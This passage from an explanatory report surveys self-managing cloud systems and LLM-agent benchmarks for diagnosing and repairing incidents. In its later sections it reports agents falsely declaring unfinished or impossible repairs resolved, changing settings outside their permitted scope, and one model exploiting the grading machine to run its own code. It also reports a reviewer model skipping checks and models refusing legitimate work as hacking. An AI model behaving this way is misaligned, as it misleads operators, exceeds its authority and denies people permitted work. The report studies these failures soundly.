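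Lijo also offers a model of how long checking ought to take. Let q be the share of results that contain an error, κ the average time needed to find an error, R the time to repair it and c the cost in minutes of missing it. Checking is worthwhile only if q is above a threshold:

q† = κ / (c − R)

Above the threshold, the best checking time is κ·ln(q/q†). With κ = 5 minutes, R = 10 and c = 600, the threshold is about 0.85 percent. The best checking time is then about 12 minutes for a tool that is wrong 10 percent of the time, and less than a minute for one that is wrong 1 percent of the time. If a missed error wasted 6,000 minutes, as one on a live system easily could, the times would rise to about 24 and 12 minutes. Better models therefore reduce checking, but when the stakes are high, checking remains necessary at lower error rates.

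Checking can also take less time because the checker checks less. Lijo had one AI model review another's short financial briefs. When he told the reviewer that the error rate was a tenth of its true value, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and 22.5 percent of the briefs went out with a wrong figure, compared with none when he gave it the true rate. The experiment involved no people, but it shows why time saved means little without a count of missed errors.

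Something similar may have happened at a software company that set out to double its engineers' output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers there. After ten months, output per developer had nearly doubled, and so had the number of changes each reviewer handled. Automated review soon covered more changes than human review, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, so the lighter checking may have done little harm. But the company kept up partly by automating review, and it's far from clear that operators could safely do the same with changes to live systems.

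Controlled studies of programmers have found both slowdowns and speedups from AI tools. In early 2025, METR, a group that evaluates AI, found that experienced developers took 19 percent longer with them. According to O'Reilly, developers who returned for a study later that year took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, with an uncertainty range of 38 percent less to 9 percent more. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many developers refused to do some tasks without AI.

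### Measurements from operations

Preparation and human attention are likely to cost more than the agent's own working time, which is rarely the problem. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) reports that one simple agent took 45 seconds per case in benchmark tests of diagnosis and was right 85.6 percent of the time. Meta has published the most useful figures on preparation and human attention.

Meta's older system, DrP, is conventional automation. Engineers write investigation procedures as code, and DrP runs them when an alert fires. Somani, Talwar and colleagues (2025) report in *DrP* that a simple or moderately complex procedure usually takes up to a day to write and a complex one takes a few days. Covering all of a team's investigations takes a few months. Meta had over 2,000 procedures, which ran about 50,000 times a day, or around 25 times each. With that much use, even a procedure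 that takes days to write can quickly save more time than it took, provided that engineers would otherwise have done the work.

Incidents in which engineers used DrP were 20 percent shorter on average. Meta originally wanted to automate investigations completely but settled for recommendations that engineers validate. Somani and colleagues say this was because procedures were hard to keep up to date as systems changed, the statistical analysis raised false alarms and missed real faults, and some engineers did not trust full automation. Meta is now adding generative AI to DrP, partly to reduce the work of setting it up.

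Diviner, a newer Meta system, uses LLM agents to investigate incidents and advise engineers. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that with the system's help, engineers took about 52 percent less time to bring an incident under control after it was detected, but their effort up to that point fell by only about 15 percent. The comparison is observational, so differences between teams or incidents may explain part of either result.

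Diviner also needed more preparation than the 5 hours in the illustration might suggest. The 52 percent reduction applies to groups whose experts had written diagnostic procedures for it. Groups without these procedures saw reductions of only 0 to 10 percent. Staff also have to approve each change to the procedures. The 15 percent counts only the effort of responding to incidents, not the preparation.

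Suppose, using invented figures, that an incident takes engineers 10 hours and preparing the agent for a service takes 100. A 15 percent saving is 1.5 hours per incident, so the agent makes up for its preparation time only at the 67th incident. Meta, which has used Diviner in several thousand incidents, can probably reach that number for its busiest services, but a small company might not. By Couch's reasoning, though, halving the length of an outage could be worth much more than the engineers' hours.

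The smaller saving in effort also fits a survey of 128 system administrators cited by Brown and colleagues. The administrators spent 8 percent of their time installing software, 9 percent configuring it, 7 percent debugging and at least 29 percent working with other people. The survey is about 20 years old and covers much more than incidents, but an agent that only diagnoses faults still leaves most of this work to people.

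Vendor surveys are less favourable, and are weaker evidence. Catchpoint's *SRE Report* (2026) asked site reliability engineers and their managers how much of their work was "toil", meaning routine manual work. The median answer rose from 20 percent to 34 percent in a year. Yet 49 percent said AI had reduced their toil, 35 percent saw no change and only 16 percent said it had increased. Both results could be true if teams filled the saved time with other operational work. Managers were more likely than engineers to report a reduction, perhaps because they see the faster summaries but not the work of checking them.

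These answers are estimates from memory, and the 14-point rise in one year is large enough that the mix of respondents may have changed. Catchpoint also sells monitoring software and recommends better monitoring as the remedy. Dynatrace's *AI is changing the reliability game for SREs*, from another monitoring vendor, similarly reports that many teams spend more time supervising AI than they expected. Neither survey shows that AI increased total work.

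Engineers who use coding agents describe cases where checking the output cancels the benefit. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), 67 engineers gave substantive answers about where they had lost time, and 18 percent of the answers mentioned verifying the agent's output. One engineer described a point where "time spent on prompting and reviewing exceeds the time savings". These cases are evidence that the agent in the table's last column can exist, but they don't show how common it is in operations.

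None of these sources measures how many hours operators spend checking each change an agent makes, the number the illustration depends on most. They also don't show how this checking varies over months of use.

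## Self-management inside cloud platforms: where narrow autonomy succeeded

For years, software inside cloud platforms has been changing live systems without anyone checking each change. It restarts programs that fail, decides how many copies of each program to run and sets how much memory each copy may use. In the break-even formula, the human time per change is close to zero. The loops that make these changes look a lot like IBM's.

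### How a Kubernetes controller works

Kubernetes is free software, originally from Google, for running programs on a group of machines (a cluster). Each program comes in a container, a package with nearly all the files it needs, and Kubernetes runs containers in small units called pods. In *Borg, Omega, and Kubernetes*, Google engineers describe Kubernetes as the third such system the company built. Borg, the first, was still Google's main system when they wrote the article.

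Kubernetes keeps a record of the state that somebody wants and of the state that exists. A controller is a loop that compares the two and acts on the difference. Kubernetes' *Controllers*, a page of the official documentation, compares it to a thermostat. Suppose a company wants five copies of its website's front end, and a machine running two of them fails:

1. An engineer has already stated the goal, five pods labelled "front end", and Kubernetes holds it in a shared store.
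2. The controller counts the pods with that label and finds three.
3. It subtracts three from five.
4. It asks the API server, the gateway to the shared store, for two more pods. A scheduler picks machines with enough room, and an agent on each machine starts the containers.
5. The controller counts again. If it finds five pods, it does nothing.

In MAPE-K terms, counting is monitoring, the subtraction covers analysis and planning, the request is execution, and the shared store holds the knowledge. *Predictive Autoscaling in Cloud-Native and Federated Cloud-Edge Computing Environments* (Kumar, Verma and Buyya, 2026) maps the whole platform's scaling tools onto the same stages. But this controller uses much less knowledge than IBM had in mind. The Apache controller needed a model of how the server reacts to its settings, and IBM's self-healing was supposed to diagnose faults. The pod controller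 needs only a target number of pods and a way to count them, and it does not diagnose why two pods disappeared.

That simplicity makes the controller robust. It acts on what it observes now, not on a memory of earlier steps, so it can resume work when it restarts after a crash. According to Kubernetes' documentation, a busy cluster may never settle, but this doesn't matter as long as the controllers keep making useful changes.

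Kubernetes has many such controllers, each with a small job, and labels stop one from deleting another's pods. They also build on each other. An autoscaler, which adjusts capacity to demand, only changes the desired number of pods, and another controller creates or removes them. Google's engineers call this "control through choreography" and think a central controller would become brittle. The arrangement resembles the ant colony that Kephart and Chess imagined, except that the controllers don't need to bargain because they all read and write the same kind of record.

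Self-healing in these platforms mostly means restarting programs. Borg regularly checks each program's health and restarts any that fail, and Kubernetes does much the same. This makes Armando Fox's quick restarts a standard feature, with the same weaknesses.

### Autopilot at Google

The best measurements come from a more ambitious system. *Autopilot* (Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues, 2020) describes how Google limits the memory and processor time that its internal programs may use. A program runs as a job, made up of interchangeable copies called tasks. Borg may kill a task that uses too much memory, so engineers who set limits by hand ask for far more than they need. Google charged teams for what they reserved, but this did little to reduce the excess.

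Autopilot watches each job's use and sets the limits itself. Its simpler method takes a high percentile or the peak of recent memory use, counts older readings for less (their weight halves every 48 hours), and adds a margin of 10 to 15 percent. The more advanced method picks the limit L with the lowest cost:

cost(L) = w_o·o(L) + w_u·u(L) + w_Δ·Δ(L)

Here o(L) counts readings above the limit, u(L) counts readings below it, and Δ(L) is 1 if the limit would change and 0 if it would not. The last term discourages frequent changes to the limit, because they can force tasks to move to other machines. Autopilot runs many versions of this rule, with different margins and different rates of discounting older data, and for each job uses the version that would have worked best in the past.

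This is a utility function with the sign reversed, and the weights roughly represent the money lost through poor service and idle hardware. But Autopilot avoids the two problems that most troubled IBM's researchers. It doesn't need a model of how a limit affects response times, because it leaves response times to the job's owner. It also rarely has to experiment. From a job's recorded memory use, it can calculate how every other limit would have scored, whereas IBM's arbiter could find a better split of servers only by trying it.

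Rzadca and colleagues compared 20,000 jobs, 5,000 for each way of setting limits. A hard limit kills a task as soon as the task exceeds it, and a soft limit does so only when the machine runs short of memory.

| How the memory limit was set | Average share of memory left unused | Job-days with no out-of-memory failure | Job-days with serious failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, hard limit | 60% | 98.7% | 807 |
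| By hand, soft limit | 46% | 97.5% | 994 |
| Autopilot, simpler method | 31% | over 99.5% | 131 |
| Autopilot, advanced method | 23% | over 99.5% | 98 |

*A job-day is one job on one day. A failure is serious here if it hits at least five tasks or a seventh of the job's tasks, whichever is more.*

Autopilot wasted less memory and caused fewer serious failures, even though reducing one tends to increase the other. The comparison wasn't randomized, because owners of large jobs had to consent to the switch, and some may have kept manual limits because their jobs were hard to predict. Rzadca and colleagues therefore also followed 500 jobs that moved to Autopilot in the same month. On average, unused memory fell from 75 to 20 percent. Total waste fell from the equivalent of 1,870 machines to 162, and job-days with an out-of-memory failure fell from 348 to 48. Almost all of these jobs switched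 from hard to soft limits at the same time, which may explain some of the drop in failures but not the drop in waste.

People changed the limits on 10,000 manually managed jobs only 334 times in a month. Assuming half an hour per change, as Google does, that is 167 hours, or about a month's work for one person. Autopilot changed limits a few hundred times as often per job. Most of its benefit therefore came from adjustments that nobody had been making because each was too small to be worth an engineer's time.

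### Winning over Google's engineers

Even with these results, adoption took a lot of work. Google first tested each new method on recorded data, then ran it beside the live system without acting on its recommendations, then gave it control of a small share of jobs. Finally, it deployed the method one cluster at a time, hours apart, with a way to roll back. Engineers who had not switched could see on their usual dashboard what Autopilot would have done with their jobs. This closely resembles the gradual handover that IBM's field researchers recommended in 2004.

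Google also turned Autopilot on by default for small jobs, which helped adoption, as it had with DB2's automatic features. Google notified users beforehand and let them opt out, and there was "practically no user backlash". Teams could plug in their own scaling rules, and within three months those rules managed 13 percent of the company's computing resources. By 2020 Autopilot handled over 48 percent of all usage.

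These figures are more than six years old. Google has since automated the related decision of how much work to put on one machine when most jobs use less than their limits. In *Take it to the Limit*, Bashir, Deng and colleagues (2021) predicted each machine's peak use and assigned work accordingly, which raised usable processor capacity by 10 to 16 percent on the production machines where they tried it.

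### The same method outside Google

Kubernetes offers a free Vertical Pod Autoscaler, which sets each pod's memory and processor time. Rzadca and colleagues write that Autopilot's simpler method directly inspired it. Many companies seem to need the autoscaler. According to Cloud Native Now's *Datadog Report Details Increased Adoption of Containers*, more than 65 percent of Kubernetes workloads use less than half of the processor time and memory they request. Yet fewer than 1 percent of the organizations covered use the autoscaler.

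The Horizontal Pod Autoscaler, which changes the number of pods, is much more widely used. Datadog's *State of Containers and Serverless* shows adoption rising from about 55 percent in early 2024 to over 64 percent in the third quarter of 2025, with 86 percent of users applying it in most of their clusters. Cloud Native Now puts adoption at over 80 percent of organizations, so the two sources probably count differently. Datadog sells monitoring software and counts its own customers, but that can't explain such a wide gap between the two autoscalers.

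This is partly because the vertical autoscaler is off by default and, as *ARC-V* (2025) describes, applies changes by evicting and restarting pods. The two autoscalers can also work against each other. The horizontal one usually measures load by what share of its requested processor time each pod uses. If the vertical one raises the request, that share falls, and the horizontal one may remove pods that the service still needs. Google uses one system for both kinds of scaling.

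The restarts, at least, are becoming avoidable. *VERA* (2026) describes a newer Kubernetes feature that changes a running container's limits without restarting the pod.

### Databases that tune themselves

Database vendors went back to IBM's vocabulary once they ran the databases themselves. Oracle has sold an Autonomous Database since 2018 and advertised 99.995 percent availability, or less than half an hour of downtime a year. That promise to customers doesn't measure how much of the work the software does without Oracle's staff.

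Microsoft has been more open about its Azure SQL Database, which continues the work of DB2's Index Advisor. If the customer allows it, the software creates an index, compares how the affected queries ran before and after, and removes the index if they got slower. In 2019 Microsoft's engineers reported that the service had improved hundreds of thousands of databases, by the company's own count. They had better evidence from experiments that replayed real queries on copies of production databases and compared the software's indexes with those people had chosen. Microsoft offers the service everywhere but leaves automatic index creation off by default.

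### What practitioners use it for

In *Self-Adaptation in Industry* (2022), Weyns, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues surveyed people who build and run software about systems that adapt themselves. They invited 355 practitioners and received 184 valid responses, 100 of them from people who had worked with such a system. They recruited through their own professional networks, so the survey can't show how common self-adaptation is in industry. It is better evidence of how practitioners use self-adaptation where they have it.

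Of those 100, 78 used self-adaptation to optimize performance, 61 to automate tasks, 51 to configure systems and 46 to detect and resolve errors. Only 15 used it to handle changes in business goals, a capability IBM had placed at the highest of its maturity levels. When they described a particular system, automatic scaling came up most often, followed by automatic tuning. Twenty-two of the descriptions covered only monitoring and analysis.

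Only 19 of the 100 respondents said that most of their systems were fully automated, while 31 called them semi-automated and 47 reported a mixture. One wrote "fully-automated till first incident". Respondents built trust mainly through extensive testing (58 mentions), monitoring (27) and human supervision (22). Formal verification, which academic researchers favour, was mentioned three times.

Three-quarters of respondents ran into difficulties at least sometimes. The most common was designing a system that adapts reliably, followed by tuning and debugging it. Others mentioned the complexity of the design, unpredictable conditions, and a shortage of people with the right skills. One respondent warned that a series of automatic actions, each acceptable on its own, can cause "outages worse than the root cause", much as two automated processes later did at DynamoDB.

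### Why autonomy spread where it did

Four conditions explain why autonomy spread in most of these cases: the equipment was uniform, the software could measure the goal, mistakes were easy to reverse, and one company controlled the whole system. Google met all four. It ran everything in containers on a small number of operating system versions. Memory use is easy to measure, and when Borg killed a task, other tasks usually took over its work. Google owned the machines, the scheduler and most of the programs.

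Supercomputers are a useful test because a single centre usually runs the whole machine and can measure memory as well as a cloud platform can. *VERA* explains that the parts of a supercomputing job depend closely on one another, so the job fails as a unit and loses all progress since its last saved checkpoint. *ARC-V* reports that when a program runs out of memory, the vertical autoscaler by default restarts it with 20 percent more. A hypothetical job that starts with 10 gigabytes but needs 40 would therefore fail eight times, since 10 × 1.2⁷ is about 36 and 10 × 1.2⁸ is about 43. Repeated restarts are a nuisance for a web server, but a long simulation might lose days of work. In 2024, *Autonomy Loops for Monitoring, Operational Data Analytics, Feedback, and Response in HPC* was still proposing ways to bring IBM's loop into supercomputer operations.

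The two Kubernetes autoscalers support the same conclusion. They run on the same clusters, for the same owners, with goals that are equally easy to measure. The horizontal autoscaler adds pods, which disturbs nothing already running, but when the vertical autoscaler changes a pod's memory, the pod has usually had to restart. The comparison isn't clean, because the vertical autoscaler has other handicaps. Kumar and colleagues note that databases and other services that store data are also harder to scale, because their copies must stay consistent. One of Weyns's respondents described such a service that was set up for peak demand and sat idle most of the time.

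Kubernetes fits less well. It runs on the machines of competing cloud providers and in companies' own data centres, so a single owner can't be strictly necessary. It does need one format for stating goals and reporting results, and IBM spent years trying to negotiate such a format with its rivals. Google worked out its approach on systems it fully controlled before giving the software away, so a single owner probably matters most while someone is still designing the interface.

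Uniform equipment isn't always necessary either, because a loop that manages one machine can adapt to it. The survey includes a mink-feeding robot that adjusts portions according to the leftovers, and factory machines that each need different settings as they wear. Uniformity matters more for reusing a solution elsewhere with little extra work. Among the respondents who rarely or never reused their solutions, the main reason was that every problem was different.

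Every system here needed a measurable goal, but that is nearly true by definition, because a control loop has to compare something with its target. How much harm a mistake does is the more informative condition. "Reversible" is slightly the wrong word for it, because Borg can't undo the killing of a task but can keep the loss small enough to be acceptable.

### Did autonomic computing succeed under other names?

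There is a good case that narrow autonomy succeeded inside cloud platforms, which now restart, resize and replace programs on a large scale without human approval. *A Survey and Taxonomy of Self-Aware and Self-Adaptive Cloud Autoscaling Systems* (2016) found that research on cloud scaling widely used IBM's loop, and *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* places Kubernetes in the same line of work.

It is harder to show that Kubernetes took its control loop from IBM. Google's engineers trace Kubernetes to Borg and Omega, and the Kubernetes documentation introduces controllers by referring to robotics and thermostats. IBM and Google may both have drawn on control engineering, in which case the success of Kubernetes supports the idea of self-management more than it supports IBM's programme.

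This success also fulfills only part of the 2001 promise. These platforms act without approval and, thanks to Kubernetes, across equipment from different vendors. Within limits that people set, they optimize and configure themselves well, but they heal mostly by restarting and do much less to protect themselves against attack. People still translate business goals into pod counts and processor-use targets.

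Engineers also still do most of the diagnosis. Rzadca and colleagues describe a job that had a slow memory leak and a manually set memory limit. After monitoring began paging engineers, they took two hours to raise the limit. Autopilot would have raised it automatically and given them more time to find the leak, though by Bainbridge's reasoning it could also have hidden the leak for longer. Another team blamed Autopilot when its job kept running out of memory, but a few weeks later it traced the problem to a rare bug in its own program that wrote to the wrong part of memory.

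## Tests on single incidents: how well LLM agents diagnose and repair

Cloud platforms restart and resize programs automatically, but engineers still have to diagnose and fix programs that keep failing. In 2024 Zhiyang Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, tested whether language models could do this work. Their paper, *The Vision of Autonomic Computing: Can LLMs Make It a Reality?*, takes its main title from Kephart and Chess's 2003 paper.

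### GPT-4 runs a sock shop

Zhang and colleagues tested LLM agents on Sock Shop, a demonstration online store that runs on Kubernetes. They gave parts of the site their own agents, all based on GPT-4 Turbo, and added a manager agent that split broad goals, such as a faster response, into tasks for the others. This arrangement resembles the "orchestrating" managers in Telford's slides for IBM. Zhang and colleagues graded the agents at five levels.

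| Level | What the agent must do | One agent alone | Manager with agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carry out a simple instruction | 100% | not tested |
| 2 | Plan and complete a task with several steps | 87% | 58% |
| 3 | Notice that something is wrong | 74% | 90% |
| 4 | Find the cause | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | Repair it | 25% | 42% |

For levels 3 to 5, the researchers replaced the product catalogue's program with a broken one, used up the catalogue's processor time, or steadily increased the site's traffic. In this small test, a single agent made 12 repair attempts, three of which worked.

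Some errors were elementary. GPT-4 Turbo got simple comparisons between numbers wrong. Another error came from an agent that was told to reduce the catalogue's processor use. It lowered the limit on the catalogue's processor time, and the catalogue stopped working. The researchers concluded that language models had reached level 3. They left self-configuration and self-protection for later work.

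Newer models have made these scores obsolete, but agents are still much better at noticing a problem than at repairing it, and they still sometimes repair a problem without diagnosing it correctly. In two of the three trials with the broken catalogue program, the manager and its agents repaired the site without identifying the cause.

### What agents can read

LLM agents need much less preparation than IBM's autonomic managers did because they can read ordinary logs and manuals. They also take less programming. Zhang and colleagues needed only a planner, which was the language model, and an executor that ran its commands, instead of separate parts for monitoring, analysis, planning and execution. The planner could already use the standard Kubernetes commands.

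GPT-4 Turbo still needed some preparation. It searched for the catalogue under the label "app" when Sock Shop used "name", and it did not have the names of the site's measurements. It could usually find the right label after several failed attempts, but the researchers saved time by putting such details in its instructions.

Later agents gather more information themselves. In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) found that 60 to 72 percent of their agents' tool calls were Kubernetes commands that only read the system's state. The agents made about 19 to 28 such calls before changing anything. Some tasks in another benchmark, Incident-Arena, let the agent edit a service's source code and rebuild it, which goes well beyond the fixed list of effectors in IBM's design.

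*Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) follows Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, through a series of real database incidents in a large technology company's message-dispatch system. The access people gave the agent limited it more than its reasoning did. In four of the incidents it also reasoned wrongly, and each time it corrected the error only with evidence from the live system that it could not get directly. Every wrong guess meant a round of deploying a change. The experts who tried to help George by telephone also lacked direct access, since they could not see his server.

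### Finding the cause

Work on benchmarks for self-healing stalled in the 2000s, but researchers have now built many. IBM contributed one of the first for LLM agents, *ITBench* (Jha et al., 2025). Agents resolved only 11.4 percent of its reliability scenarios.

A year later, IBM and the testing firm Artificial Analysis turned part of this benchmark into *ITBench-AA* (2026), which tests only diagnosis. A model searches recorded data from 59 Kubernetes incidents and lists the components that caused each one. When the test launched in May, Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest with 47 percent, followed by GPT-5.5 with 46 percent.

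These scores understate how often the models found the cause. A model that misses any true cause gets zero for that attempt. If it finds them all, its score is the share of the components on its list that are true causes, so listing one correct cause and one component that is not a cause scores 50 percent. An operator might be happy with a list of two components. Long investigations scored badly under this rule because models that kept looking tended to add symptoms, or even the software that had injected the fault, to their lists. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which scored 30 percent, took 83 turns per task, compared with 31 for GPT-5.5.

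SREGym, published in the same month, gives agents a live system instead of a recording. For each of its 90 problems, the agent submits a diagnosis in ordinary language and then attempts a repair. Another language model grades the diagnosis by answering nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent named the component where the fault began. A human expert who checked 100 of these grades agreed with 95. Software checks the repair by examining the system.

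Clark and colleagues tested two general coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and a specialized agent called Stratus. They ran each problem both in an otherwise healthy system and in one with unrelated disturbances, such as a program that briefly crashes and recovers.

| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both | Both, with disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% | 53.7% |
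| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% | 39.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 45.9% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% | 26.7% |

The disturbances lowered every agent's diagnosis score. The agents treated the first plausible anomaly as the cause, and sometimes found evidence of the real fault but dismissed it because it was unrelated to the anomaly they were pursuing. Real data centres always have minor disturbances like these, so the last column is probably more realistic.

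Thirteen of the problems involved kinds of failure that earlier benchmarks had left out. On these, without disturbances, Claude Code's combined score fell to 28.2 percent and Codex's to 15.4 percent. In one problem, a machine occasionally failed to read data from its disk. In every run, Stratus and Claude Code attributed the failure to the application's error handling, and neither proposed checking the disk.

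Another problem used a hotel-booking application that gave up on a request after 50 milliseconds and retried it up to 30 times. Under heavy traffic, a brief shortage of processor time made requests time out and retry all at once, and the retries kept the system overloaded after the shortage ended. Agents reliably found the retry settings but did not connect them with the shortage, and no agent identified both parts of any such failure. This resembles the two controllers that are stable separately but unstable together, so the old difficulty with interacting loops now affects diagnosis too.

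*ORCA-Bench* (2026) gives a lower estimate, with the best models finding the correct cause only 25 percent of the time. Traversal, a vendor, built the test with researchers at Cornell Tech and Columbia. It uses 50 gigabytes of data from a system of 19 services. Diagnosis results range from 25 to 73 percent depending on the test and the models, so a score on one benchmark is weak evidence of how well agents would do elsewhere.

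### Repair without diagnosis, and the reverse

Stratus repaired more of the SREGym problems than it diagnosed. Its repair rate splits into two parts. After a correct diagnosis, which it reached 61.5 percent of the time, it made a successful repair in 89.2 percent of cases. After a wrong one, it still succeeded in 61.5 percent (the match is a coincidence):

0.615 × 0.892 + 0.385 × 0.615 = 0.549 + 0.237 ≈ 0.785

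About 30 percent of its successful repairs therefore followed a wrong diagnosis. Sometimes an agent applied a familiar remedy to a familiar symptom, and sometimes it saw that the failure persisted, dropped its first theory and tried another. Clark and colleagues attribute Stratus's high repair rate to its ability to undo a failed attempt before making the next one. Patterson's group built an undo function for e-mail on the same idea in 2002, but for human operators instead of agents.

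Kephart argued that a rough diagnosis is often good enough, and these results support that. But if the explanation is wrong, the team may not know what to change to prevent the next incident, even though the service is working again.

*Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (Qi, Luan and colleagues, 2026) examines the opposite failure, a correct diagnosis followed by a bad repair. Its benchmark, R2Act, contains 302 incidents in a demonstration shop on Kubernetes. A model has to name the faulty service and the type of fault, then choose an action, a target and any further details the action requires. The researchers tested models from the Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax, DeepSeek and GLM families. With retrieved reference material, the models named the right service in 91.4 to 99.7 percent of incidents but proposed a valid repair in only 36.8 to 60.3 percent. Even when a model identified both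 the service and the fault type correctly, its repair was invalid 39.5 to 62.0 percent of the time.

One kind of fault accounts for much of the gap between diagnosis and repair. In 96 of the incidents, the researchers interfered with DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. All five models usually identified the service in these incidents, but none produced a valid repair. For the model tested further, repairs often failed because the plan omitted a required detail, the dependency that needed fixing. GLM, the best model, made valid repairs in 182 of the 302 incidents, which is 88 percent of the 206 that didn't involve DNS faults.

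The researchers also ran the Qwen model's repairs on a live cluster. Of the 302 plans, 146 were valid, and all 146 restored the service. But the researchers counted a recovery only if the plan was already on the list of valid ones, so the test could not detect an "invalid" repair that worked. The benchmark's use of Chaos Mesh, a fault-injection tool, is also a problem. Clark and colleagues object to such tools because they create symptoms with no underlying defect, so the agent has nothing to repair except the tool's own interference.

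R2Act's best evidence about the value of prepared knowledge comes from testing GLM with and without retrieved material. GLM named the right service 99.7 percent of the time either way, but the material raised its rate of valid repairs from 31.5 to 60.3 percent. A fixed table that assigned one action to each fault type reached 59.9 percent when the researchers gave it the correct diagnosis. So for common faults, the database of symptoms and remedies that IBM's researchers found laborious to fill would still be useful.

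### Does the repair hold?

A service can look healthy right after a repair and fail again at the next restart. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built around this problem. It has 20 tasks on three applications: a copy of the workplace chat program Slack, a business-management system and an online shop. The largest application runs 35 pods. An agent has an hour, can read logs and measurements, and is allowed to change only certain things. When it declares the repair finished or runs out of time, two automatic checks begin.

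The first tests the outcome by measuring how many requests succeed and how long they take while simulated customers keep using the application for three minutes. The results must fall within limits that the researchers set beforehand from a healthy copy of the system.

The second tests safety and durability. The software restarts the repaired service or triggers the fault again to see whether the repair holds. It also checks that the agent stayed within its permitted scope and left protected data intact. This catches shortcuts such as emptying a queue of unfinished work, which would improve the measurements but harm customers.

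An attempt must pass both checks to succeed. For every task, the researchers confirmed that a known good repair passes and that doing nothing fails. They ran ten models at every available level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts. The models made 3,000 attempts in total.

GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 59 percent of its 300 attempts across all effort levels. That average is safer to use than the paper's scores for the best single configuration, which conflict. The conclusion reports 65 percent for GPT-6 Astra at its second-highest effort level, which would be 39 passes in the 60 attempts each configuration had, but the task-by-task results show 36 passes, or 60 percent. The abstract reports 64.3 percent for the best configuration without naming it. No whole number of passes out of 60 gives that figure, but 36 out of 56 does, so the abstract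 may describe the same configuration with four attempts left out, though this is a guess.

Even this average has an uncertainty range of 43 to 74 percent, because it depends heavily on which 20 tasks the researchers chose. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54 percent of its attempts and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 44 percent. The study did not include the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which would probably do better. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 18 points higher than Claude Opus 5, although GPT-6 Sol scored only two points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol.

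### Knowing when to stop

Half of the agents took their first correct action within about three minutes. Of the 2,967 attempts with usable records, 55 percent included every action in the researchers' own solution, but only 59 percent of those passed.

This leaves 672 attempts in which the agent carried out the full solution and still failed. In 340 of them, only the outcome check failed. Sometimes a queue was still clearing or a service was still restarting when the agent declared success. More often the agent had not cleaned up damage left by the fault, such as duplicated records. Nearly all the others failed the safety check, often because the agent kept making changes. In 145 attempts, it moved a maintenance job from one unsafe time to another. In 38, it corrected the number of database connections and then raised it above the permitted maximum.

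Fu and colleagues conclude that knowing when to stop is the agents' main bottleneck. Their counts support this only if stopping too soon is defined broadly, because about 65 percent of the failed attempts never included the full solution. In the twelve tasks with more than one fault, agents often fixed one fault and left another. Only 15 of these 595 partial repairs passed, but the agents declared 549 of them complete.

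The other common failures overlap. In 782 failed attempts the repair did not survive a restart or the next trigger, and in 448 the agent changed a setting outside its permitted scope. Another 317 never declared the repair finished. This last problem accounted for about a third of GPT-6 Astra's failures, but only about a twentieth of Claude Fable 5.1's. (The paper counts 1,948 failures in this analysis, but its results tables imply 1,861, so the exact shares are uncertain.)

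Agents that declared success within two minutes of completing the full solution passed 72 percent of the time, while those that took ten minutes or more passed 19 percent. This seems to conflict with the finding that agents stop too early. Part of the explanation is that agents have more reason to keep working when something still looks wrong. But quick finishers also did better among attempts at the same task, and agents that made no further changes passed more often than those that did. After a repair, it is sensible for an agent to watch the system under load without changing it.

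In a small side experiment, the researchers altered one task so that a hidden process restored the fault about once a second, which made a lasting repair impossible. In 11 of 17 attempts, the agent still reported that it had resolved the problem, each time after running one test that happened to succeed in the moment before the fault returned. The outcome check rejected all 11 reports. An operator who read only the agent's account would have had no reason to doubt it, because the test it described had succeeded.

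An instruction alone is also not enough to keep an agent within its permitted scope. In an earlier version of one task, the researchers forgot to tell the agent what to submit, and Claude Opus 5 found a weakness in the grading machine and ran its own code there. The researchers could not establish how common such behaviour was. When they asked four models to look for attempts to game the test, Claude Opus 5 flagged 15 percent of the attempts and GPT-6 Astra flagged 68 percent.

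Agents can also be too cautious. Some models initially refused tasks because their safeguards misclassified the work as hacking. Retrying usually solved this, but an operator may not have time to retry during an outage.

### How much better are people?

*DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds a comparison with people, which the scores so far lack. It tested human database administrators and automated systems on the same 106 scenarios in PostgreSQL, a widely used free database. Each scenario had live traffic and several possible repairs. The administrators safely repaired 99 scenarios (93.4 percent), while the best automated system safely repaired 19 (17.9 percent).

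The eight automated systems were six general models and two specialized database agents running on GPT-5.5. On average, they correctly diagnosed 32.7 percent of the scenarios and repaired 19.6 percent, but only 12.4 percent safely. More than a third of the successful repairs therefore broke a safety rule. On the harder scenarios, the systems safely repaired only 7.6 percent.

Chen and colleagues published this result in July 2026, before GPT-6. Agents have probably closed some of the gap since then, but closing all of it would take a very large improvement. Trained people could nearly always find a safe repair, which also suggests that these benchmarks aren't simply unfair, at least for databases.

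Databases are a hard case because a restart cannot bring back lost data. *DiagDBench* (2026), a later benchmark with 454 expert-annotated test cases, found persistent limitations in several database agents. It also provides 6,940 synthetic cases for training, and Clark and colleagues want to use SREGym for training too. That could bring rapid progress, since an automatic check can score far more practice repairs than a person can. But agents trained this way would learn to satisfy the check, so it matters more that the check covers durability and side effects.

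### What an attempt costs

Fu and colleagues also recorded the cost of each attempt at the model providers' prices. Dividing the average cost by the pass rate gives the cost per successful repair, including the cost of failed attempts.

| Model | Attempts passed | Cost per attempt | Cost per successful repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59% | $3.28 | $5.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | $2.00 | $3.70 |
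| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44% | $3.99 | $9.07 |
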